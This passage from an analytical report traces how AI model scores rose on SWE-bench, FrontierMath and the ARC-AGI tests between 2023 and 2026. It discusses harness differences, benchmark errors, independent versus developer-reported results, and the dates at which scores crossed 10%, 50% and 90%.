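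Differences in harness must account for much of the rest. Scores improved significantly when Epoch AI overhauled its harness in February 2026, adding new tools and raising the limits on how much text a model may process. An early independent score can therefore be too low, just as a developer's score can be too high.

However, elaborate software has lost most of the advantage it had in 2024. In July 2025 the official SWE-bench site announced that mini-SWE-agent, a harness of 100 lines of Python, had reached 65% on Verified. The SWE-bench team now uses it for a leaderboard on which every model has only a command line, so that differences between scores come from the models. Vals AI also uses it, and found that GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the tasks with it but 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% with it and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Models that can search,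 edit and test on their own seem to need less help from the software around them.

The two kinds of score passed 80% five months apart, Anthropic's with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Vals AI's with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The scores for Opus 5 are nearly the same, at 96.0% according to *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* (Polinder, 2026) and 97.0% at Vals AI.

The top score on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard has sometimes been lower and sometimes higher than the scores developers reported for their own models. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) reports a top score of 68.2% as of 25 May 2025, several points below what Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4 that month. A later version of the study, *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026), reports a top score of 76.8% among the 133 entries on the leaderboard by 18 September 2025,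 above GPT-5's 74.9%.

Some entries are also dated before Verified existed, because the organisers gave older systems, such as SWE-agent, the dates of their Lite entries. A chart drawn from the leaderboard therefore starts months before the test's release. These entries help estimate when a system could first have passed 10%, but nobody could have known those scores at the time.

### SWE-bench Pro, from 23% to 80%

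SWE-bench Pro appeared in September 2025 with harder tasks. According to Codesota, a website that tracks benchmark records, the benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained projects, many of them business software. The tasks are divided into a public set, a set from commercial code and a held-out set that model developers do not see. Almost all published scores are for the 731 public tasks.

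OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro in eight months, but does not name the models. The starting figure is consistent with the roughly 23% that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored when the test came out. The final figure is the score of Claude Fable 5, which LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* also lists at 80.3%. Anthropic announced that model on 9 June 2026, according to CodingFleet (2026), a vendor of coding tools.

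In between, on 16 April, The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with benchmark-leading coding and agentic performance* (2026) reported 64.3% for Opus 4.7 and 57.7% for GPT-5.4. Only Anthropic's models made the latest gains on Pro. In July 2026, Kaliaperumal still put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6% on Pro, about 15 points behind Fable 5, although Vals AI had Sol slightly ahead on Verified.

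These scores come from different harnesses, which adds some noise. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 50.2% and 55.4% on Pro in three agent systems. The odds of success differ by a factor of about 1.2 across that range, but by a factor of 13 between 23.3% and 80.3%. Differences in harness could explain much of the rise only if the first harness was very poor.

Scores rose far more on Pro than on Verified over the same months, but much of the difference comes from measuring the rise in percentage points. In Vals AI's runs on Verified, GPT-5 scored 69.0% and Fable 5 scored 95.0%, a rise of 26 points against 57 on Pro. The odds of solving a task rose by a factor of 8.5 on Verified and 13 on Pro. By this measure, the models improved by roughly similar amounts on the two tests, and Verified scores rose by fewer points because they had less room left to rise.

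The Pro record stops in the summer of 2026. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation to use the test. Morph (2026), another vendor, reported that by mid-September there was no Pro score for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

### What changing the test does to the record

If a chart joins scores from the original SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified into one line, part of the rise is due to the removal of impossible tasks. Codesota's chart of Verified scores, for example, begins with Claude 2's 1.96% in October 2023 and reaches 87.6% in April 2026. The 1.96% comes from the original 2,294 tasks, and Verified was released ten months later.

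OpenAI's launch figures show roughly how large that part is. GPT-4o with the harness Agentless solved 16% of the original test and 33.2% of Verified, so the change of tasks alone multiplied the odds of solving a task by about 2.6. Verified is also somewhat easier, since fewer than 10% of its tasks would take a developer over an hour, compared with 22% of the originals. The easier tasks explain only part of the gain, because OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

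If the same factor held for other systems, Claude 2's 1.96% would correspond to about 5% on Verified, and the best full-set score of August 2024, 20%, to about 39%. The second figure is plausible, as the best Verified score was 45% by October. But the factor comes from a single run of one model, and it may differ for weaker or stronger systems.

The table gives the elapsed time within each set of tasks and across the splice.

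| Comparison | Start | End | Elapsed time | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the original SWE-bench | 1.96%, October 2023 | 20%, August 2024 | 10 months | 13 |
| Within Verified | 33.2%, August 2024 | 97.0%, July 2026 | 23 months | 65 |
| Within Pro (public tasks) | 23.3%, September 2025 | 80.3%, June 2026 | 8 months | 13 |
| Across the original and Verified (spliced) | 1.96%, October 2023 | 97.0%, July 2026 | 33 months | 1,600, or about 620 after adjusting for the change of tasks |

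The splice exaggerates the gain but hardly changes how long it took. Even on the adjusted scale, a system solved about 5% of tasks in October 2023, and its successors solved about 97% by July 2026.

The same adjustment roughly divides the gains between agent software and new models. SWE-agent multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's odds by 11. Its 12.47% on the full test corresponds to about 27% on Verified, and the odds must grow by another factor of almost 90 to reach Claude Opus 5's 97%. New models must have supplied nearly all of that increase, because Opus 5 reached its score in a simpler harness than SWE-agent. So software produced most of the early progress, from 2% to past 10%, and new models produced most of what followed. Some of the models' gains may come from memorised fixes.

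### The crossing dates

The dates below are based on raw scores because there is no settled ceiling for any of the three sets. The generations are successive Anthropic models, which held most of the records.

| | Original SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the test | October 2023 | August 2024 | September 2025 |
| 10% | March or April 2024 (Devin, SWE-agent) | Before release (SWE-agent, by April 2024) | Before release (GPT-5 or earlier) |
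| 50% | Not reached by August 2024 (best 20%) | December 2024 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | November 2025 to March 2026 (Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.4) |
| 90% | – | April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | Not reached (80.3% in June 2026) |
| Months from 10% to 50% | More than 4 | About 8, of which 4 after release | At least 2 |
| Months from 50% to 90% | – | 16 | – |
| Anthropic generations from 10% to 50% | – | 2 | At least 1 |
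| Anthropic generations from 50% to 90% | – | 6 | – |

The date when scores on SWE-bench Pro first passed 50% is given as a range because Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, can pass 50%, but the runs that show this may be later. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 57.7%.

On the way to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's models were Claude 3 Opus and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The two steps took 8 and 16 months, close to the 9 and 18 months that OpenAI's models took for the same steps on MATH, although the early gains on SWE-bench came from software and those on MATH from new models.

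Scores took about two years to climb from 10% to 90%, counting from SWE-agent's entry. Mythos Preview was not on general sale when it passed 90%. For a model that customers could use, the date is June 2026, when Digital Applied already listed Vals AI's score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5.

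## The score record of FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath because scores on MATH and similar tests had become too high to distinguish the leading models. When it released the new test in November 2024, every model it tried scored under 2%. In June 2026 the best model scored 87% on a second version of the test. Epoch AI had corrected or removed 42% of the problems for that version, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

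### How the test works

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original problems, none of which had appeared in print or online. systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath* describes three tiers of difficulty. Tier 1 problems are close to hard undergraduate or olympiad mathematics and take a strong mathematician several hours each. Tier 2 problems are graduate material and take a specialist a day or more. Tier 3 problems resemble small research projects and take several days. Epoch AI completed this set of 300 problems in February 2025.

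Tier 4 followed in July 2025 with 50 harder problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Each author spent some weeks on a short research project in their own field, then condensed the result into a question whose answer a program can check.

For each problem, the model can reason at length and run code before submitting a short Python function that returns the answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression. Epoch AI asked problem writers for problems whose answers someone would have less than a 1% chance of guessing without doing most of the mathematics, so guessing scores about zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* sets a limit of one million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per problem. Until November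 2025 the limit was 100,000.

FrontierMath's grading program checks only the answer, so a model can earn credit without using the reasoning the problem's author had in mind. Jay Pantone, who works on combinatorics, found that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had each solved one of his Tier 4 problems with a numerical shortcut. On one problem, GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Other solutions held up well. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, which the model also solved.

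In the one small human comparison, about 40 strong mathematics students and experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in eight teams with internet access, spent four and a half hours on 23 problems from Tiers 1 to 3. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. The teams had little time and many fields to cover, so these results are weak evidence of what a specialist could do with a problem in their own area.

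### OpenAI's funding and access

OpenAI commissioned the first 300 FrontierMath problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and got it only ahead of the o3 announcement in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement, and Epoch AI has since said that it should have been more open with them.

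According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, as of March 2026 OpenAI had the text of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. No other developer has this access. It could favour OpenAI's models, but they have not done significantly better on the problems the company can see.

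### Tiers 1 to 3, from under 2% to 89%

The first test covered six models, including o1-preview, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the 119 problems then ready. A month after FrontierMath's release, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. But when OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI ran the test itself and got about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported.

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI's methods page for the first version, gives three possible reasons why OpenAI's score was higher than Epoch AI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, or let the model compute for longer. It also used a different set of problems, 180 from November 2024, whereas Epoch AI used the 290 private problems of the finished set. There is direct evidence for the second reason, because Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive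 test-time compute settings". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* adds that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, and that the model behind the higher figure had more computing power than the one on sale.

The odds of success at 25.2% are three times the odds at 10%. A higher token limit alone would probably not produce that difference. When Epoch AI gave GPT-5 ten times the tokens, its score rose from 25% to 29%, which multiplied the odds by about 1.2. However, OpenAI may have used far more than ten times the usual number of tokens in December.

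The same thing happened with o3-mini, a smaller model. According to the post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported a score of over 32% and Epoch AI measured 11%, so the odds of a correct answer were almost four times higher in OpenAI's test. The similarity of the gaps for the two models suggests that the cause was how OpenAI ran the test.

The table lists the main scores after that. The second version of the test starts with Claude Fable 5.

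| Date | Model | Score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Six models | Under 2% | 119 early problems |
| December 2024 | o3 (OpenAI's run) | 25.2% | 180 early problems |
| April 2025 | o3 (Epoch AI's run) | About 10% | Version 1 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | Version 1 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | Version 1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 40.7% | Version 1 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | Version 1 |
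| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | Version 2 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.0% | Version 2 |

The GPT-5.2 figure comes from Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 cracked a 20-year math problem*, and OpenAI reported the one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025), published when no single run had passed 29%, projected that models would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. They did, but only on the benchmark's second version. Errors in the first version's problems probably made 70% unreachable for any model.

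The 57% ceiling implied by the count of errors may be slightly too low, because some flawed problems can probably still be answered as the author intended, for instance when the missing assumption is obvious. Two results suggest this. By October 2025, models had together matched the answer key on 165 of the 290 problems, which is also 57%. If that were the ceiling, they would already have solved every sound problem at least once, even though the best single run had solved only about half of them. With a 57% ceiling, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would also correct to 88%, slightly above Fable 5's score on the repaired problems, which was the highest of any model. The true ceiling was therefore probably a few points higher, perhaps 60% or a little more.

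Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published with version 2 on 12 June, reports that all scores rose while the ranking of the models stayed similar. The jump in the table from 50% to 87% thus reflects improvements in both the models and the problems. No later record for Tiers 1 to 3 is as well documented. OpenAI's results table for GPT-6 Astra gives a FrontierMath score only for Tier 4.

### Tier 4, from three problems to all of them

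Tier 4 has a cleaner series of records because Epoch AI ran most of the tests itself. It also has few private problems, 48 in version 1 and 41 in version 2, so percentages are easy to convert into the number of problems solved.

| Date | Model | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** | | | **of 48** |
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | 3 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 |
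| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | 19 |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% | 23 |
| **Version 2** | | | **of 41** |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | All |

The starting score comes from Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction market that opened on the day of the announcement. The early record scores were close together, and their order was partly due to chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved one more problem than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a difference that is not statistically significant.

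Gemini 3 Pro's 19% may be too low. Repeated errors connecting to Google's servers stopped three of its 48 attempts, and Epoch AI counted those as wrong. If the model had solved all three, it would have scored 25%.

The largest step on version 1 came in January 2026, from GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that the automated set-up kept timing out, so staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. In one run, the model solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved between them, plus four that no model had solved before. One problem's author thought models still failed on it because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. He had discovered that the truth was more subtle only when he tried to prove the assumption in his own research.

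A system of cooperating agents, rather than a single model, set the last record on version 1. AgentWiki's *FrontierMath* reports a score of 48% for Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, compared with 19% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system's odds of solving a problem are about four times as high as the model's, a smaller gain than the elevenfold increase in odds that SWE-agent gave GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench.

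Anthropic's models improved faster than OpenAI's in this period. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. Fable 5 reached 88% a few months later. The change in benchmark version explains only a little of this rise. Even if the new problems had doubled Opus 4.5's score to 20%, Fable 5's odds of solving a problem would be almost 30 times as high.

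Fable 5 also scored about the same on Tier 4 (88%) as on the three easier tiers (87%). The tiers reflect how long human experts need to solve the problems. GPT-5.4 Pro had still scored lower on Tier 4 than on the easier tiers, at 38% against 50% on version 1. By June 2026, a problem's tier no longer did much to predict whether the best model would get it wrong.

Some mathematicians had expected Tier 4 to last much longer. When Epoch AI published sample problems, it wrote that AI might not solve some of them for decades. By September 2026, 14 months after the release, GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved problem, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The problem was one of Pantone's, and he said this time the solution was fairly close to his own.

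At the end of September, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on Tier 4. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which takes its figures from Epoch AI's data files, lists Claude Opus 5.5 third with 95.0%, about two problems behind. Tier 4 no longer separates the leaders, but the other models are still spread widely, with Gemini 4 Argon at 78.0%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 39.0% and Grok 4.7 at 17.1%. The perfect score also shows that 100% is attainable on version 2, since any wrong answer left in the key would have cost the model a point.

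### The two versions on one scale

Some older models have scores on both versions, so they can be compared with newer models on the same problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (12.5%) on version 1, and eight of 41 (19.5%) when Epoch AI reran it on the day version 2 was released. On version 2, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about 75%, Fable 5 87.8% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%. The odds of solving a problem rose by a factor of 165 over the eleven months from GPT-5 Pro to Astra.

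| Model | Released | Tier 4, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% |

These reruns also give a rough way to convert scores between the versions. GPT-5 Pro's version 1 score was 64% of its version 2 score. The ratio for GPT-5.5 is about 53%, though it compares the Pro model on version 1 with the ordinary model at maximum effort on version 2. The two ratios fall on either side of the 60% ceiling that Epoch AI's error count implies for version 1 of Tier 4. On version 1, 10% of that ceiling is 2.9 of the 48 problems, and 50% is 14.4.

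The benchmark has so few problems that one could move any of the three crossing dates by months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of them public, so each of the 41 private problems is worth 2.4 points. The sampling error of a single run is about 5 points at 88% and 8 points at 50%. o4-mini solved three problems at the launch, just enough for the 10% mark, and with two the date would move from July to October 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, and with one fewer it would have missed the 50% mark, which GPT-5.4 Pro would then have been the first to reach, in March. The 90% mark requires 37 of the 41 problems. OpenAI reports 87.8% for Fable 5, or 36 problems, while the QbitAI article reports 90.2%, or 37, which would move the crossing from September to June 2026.

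### The crossing dates

The table corrects version 1 scores for the errors, using a ceiling of 57% to 64% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 60% for Tier 4. Where the date depends on one problem or a few points, the table gives both possible dates. It uses Epoch AI's own runs wherever they exist. The generations are again OpenAI's, with the smaller o3-mini and o4-mini counted in the o3 generation.

| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
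|---|---|---|
| Release of the test | November 2024 | July 2025 |
| 10% | Early 2025 (o3-mini) | July 2025 (o4-mini) or October 2025 (GPT-5 Pro) |
| 50% | October 2025 (GPT-5) or November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | January 2026 (GPT-5.2 Pro) or March 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| 90% | Not reached by July 2026 (89.0%) | June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) or September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Months from 10% to 50% | 7 to 10 | 3 to 8 |
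| Months from 50% to 90% | More than 8 | 3 to 8 |
| OpenAI generations from 10% to 50% | 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 |
| OpenAI generations from 50% to 90% | More than 3 | 3 or 4 |

On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.6 Sol was within sampling error of 90% in July 2026, since a single run on 285 private problems has an error of about 2 points at that level. Who runs the test affects the dates more than sampling error does. If OpenAI's own figures count, the 10% mark moves to December 2024, with o3. The 50% mark moves to early 2025, when the company reported 32% for o3-mini, at least eight months before any Epoch AI run reached that level.

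Scores on Tier 4 rose from 10% to 90% in between 8 and 14 months, compared with two to three years on MATH and GPQA, but the rise took a similar number of model releases. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in six steps (GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and 6), while the same rise took five steps on MATH and at least seven on GPQA. The company now releases new versions every couple of months, and some of the steps are small. Much of the apparent acceleration therefore reflects more frequent releases as well as faster progress.

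### Unsolved problems

Epoch AI has moved on to problems that no mathematician has solved, announcing FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro tried the problems in March and solved none. In July, the benchmark had 15 active problems, of which AI had solved one.

On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI added a larger set of problems to FrontierMath, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of them, picked 68 that he considers significant and difficult, all of them open in August 2026. For each problem, a model has 72 hours and $300 of computing to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

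GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. The scores are low partly because each solution needs a computer-checked proof. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, its written proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI expects solutions to enter the training data of later models. It can then compare models using only problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

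## The score records of ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The three ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles and games that untrained people can solve, whereas most people cannot solve the problems in MATH and FrontierMath. Models still failed nearly all of the ARC-AGI tasks for years. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first test in November 2019 with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a particular task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any skill by supplying enough training data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills.

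### How the puzzles work

A task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. All the pairs follow one rule, such as turning every enclosed area yellow. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new input grid, getting every cell right. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, so guessing scores about zero.

ARC Prize explains the design in its paper on the newest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each task has its own rule, so a system cannot memorise the answers. Each task also has only a handful of examples, too few for the statistical pattern-matching that works on large datasets. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, not language or facts.

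ARC Prize publishes some tasks for practice. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which it does not publish but has to send to the companies' servers during a test. Contest entries run offline on a fully private set. The commercial model scores below come from the semi-private sets.

### ARC-AGI-1, from contest programs to o3

The first contest took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the private tasks with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Entries of this kind dominated for the next three years. Contest software passed 10% within months of the test's release, but it could only solve ARC puzzles.

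General language models stayed near zero much longer. According to Chollet, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, although developers had enormously increased the size and training data of their models. In the summer of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the first general model to score clearly above 10%, with 14%.

ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best score in its competition, which offered over $1 million in prizes, rose from 33% to 55.5% in the same year. The main advance was test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters on a task's examples before it answers. Teams on a separate leaderboard made similar progress using large commercial models and about a thousand times the computing budget.

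In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of o3. Chollet reported that it scored 75.7% with the amount of computing that the leaderboard's rules allowed, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much. The odds of solving a task had risen by a factor of about 60 since GPT-4o came out seven months earlier.

OpenAI has published little about how o3 worked. Like o1, it had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and it made several attempts at each task. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through many lines of reasoning, each in effect a plain-language program for changing the grid, and that a second model graded them. OpenAI did not confirm this. The reasoning itself seems to have raised o3's score. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* notes that base models, which answer without such reasoning, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

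OpenAI had also trained o3, unlike GPT-4o, on about three quarters of the public training tasks. The rules allowed this, since Chollet had published those tasks for training. But ARC Prize had no version of o3 without this training to compare it with, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had contributed.

As on FrontierMath, the released o3 scored lower than the version OpenAI had shown. ARC Prize measured the released model at 53% with medium reasoning effort in April 2025. The top score passed 90% in December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5%.

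ARC-AGI-1 is now saturated. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, ten releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between June and November 2026 all score 98.5%. This is unlikely to be chance, and the models probably fail the same one or two tasks. If those tasks are ambiguous, 98.5% is the ceiling.

### ARC-AGI-2, from a few percent to 96%

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its grids look like those of ARC-AGI-1, but a task may require applying several rules in sequence or interpreting symbols. Over 400 untrained people tried the tasks, and ARC Prize kept only those that people could solve. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1. Models at first scored a few percent, including the o3 preview, which had reached 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1.

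The table lists the main scores of models and systems on the semi-private set.

| Date | Model or system | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best models at launch | A few percent |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 15.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
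| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

The figures for late 2025 come from ARC Prize (2025). The company Poetiq builds software around other developers' models, and its system has a model refine its own answers repeatedly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% without such software.

The 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 had 1,455 teams. A team from Nvidia won with 24%, at $0.20 per task. The team trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on artificially generated puzzles and added test-time training. A year later the winning score was 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

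The test hardly separates the top models any more. The semi-private set has 120 tasks, so the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra is a single task, while the sampling error of one run at that level is about two tasks. The scores of smaller and cheaper models still differ widely. In ARC Prize's tests in October and November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%.

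### ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March 2026 and replaces the still grids with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player had to learn on earlier ones.

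ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. ARC Prize published 25 as a demonstration and split the other 110 equally between a semi-private and a fully private set. The hidden games are harder, and ARC Prize made them different from the public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

To score a level, ARC Prize divides the human player's action count by the system's and squares the result. It counts actions because a program that tries everything at random could finish some levels without understanding the game. Counting actions also lets people and machines be compared on the same scale. Only moves in the game count, so longer reasoning between moves doesn't lower a model's score.

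In a game with five levels, the first level counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for one third. ARC Prize stops a run once the system has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any completed level scores at least 4%.

Quite different performances can therefore produce a score of 0.4%. A system that finished only the first level of every game, using about four times as many actions as the human player, would get 0.4%. A system that matched the human player on the first level of about three of the 55 semi-private games and completed nothing else would get the same score. Neither system would have solved a single game.

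ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a human score of 100%, which means that people can solve every game, not that the average person would score 100%. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished all its levels. The human action count for a level comes only from players who completed that level. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48%.

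### From 0.4% to 81% in under eight months

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. The model's replies, including any notes, carry over from turn to turn. ARC Prize wanted to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of the people who build software for it. It had tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness from Duke University, whose builders had seen only three of the public games. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a game they had not seen, but the score stayed at 0% on another.

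| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The launch figures differ a little between sources. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. The 20 April version of ARC Prize's paper lists Gemini at 0.40% and Opus 4.6 at 0.50%. If the later figures are right, GPT-5.5's 0.43% was not a record. The crossing dates are the same either way, since all of these scores are under 1%.

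The series also has a break at Claude Opus 4.8. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports a change to the standard prompt, made after GPT and Gemini models had responded to the original differently from other models. Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain over GPT-5.5 may come from the new prompt.

Claude Opus 5's score was the most surprising, at nearly four times the previous record, set 15 days earlier. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five demonstration games that no model had beaten. ARC Prize had time to test it only at its "high" setting, not its maximum.

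The rise looks steadier on the odds scale. Each new record from Opus 4.8 onwards multiplied the odds by between 2.6 and 5.6. Opus 5 multiplied them by about 5, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The ARC-AGI-3 score isn't a chance of success, so the odds here only stretch out the two ends of the scale. But on this scale, progress seems to have continued during the months when scores were under 1%.

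The squaring also makes early progress look faster than it is. If a system finishes the same levels in half as many actions, its score quadruples. The rise from 0.43% to 1.5% could therefore have come entirely from using fewer actions, with no additional levels completed.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that, unlike the standard one, uses OpenAI's own features for keeping a model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's results page shows scores from this kind of harness for the newest models, so it lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5%. That model scored 49.8% on the standard harness, according to Faisal. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which leads.

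### How the models under 1% failed

ARC Prize recorded every move and the model's reasoning to see where the weakest runs went wrong. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of the two models on the public games. ARC Prize staff wrote down the correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the official test, so the analysis uses separate runs in which the testers prompted it to describe its reasoning.

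Models most often failed because they noticed what an action did but didn't work out the action's purpose. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had noted that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it never combined these facts into a plan and scored 0% on the game.

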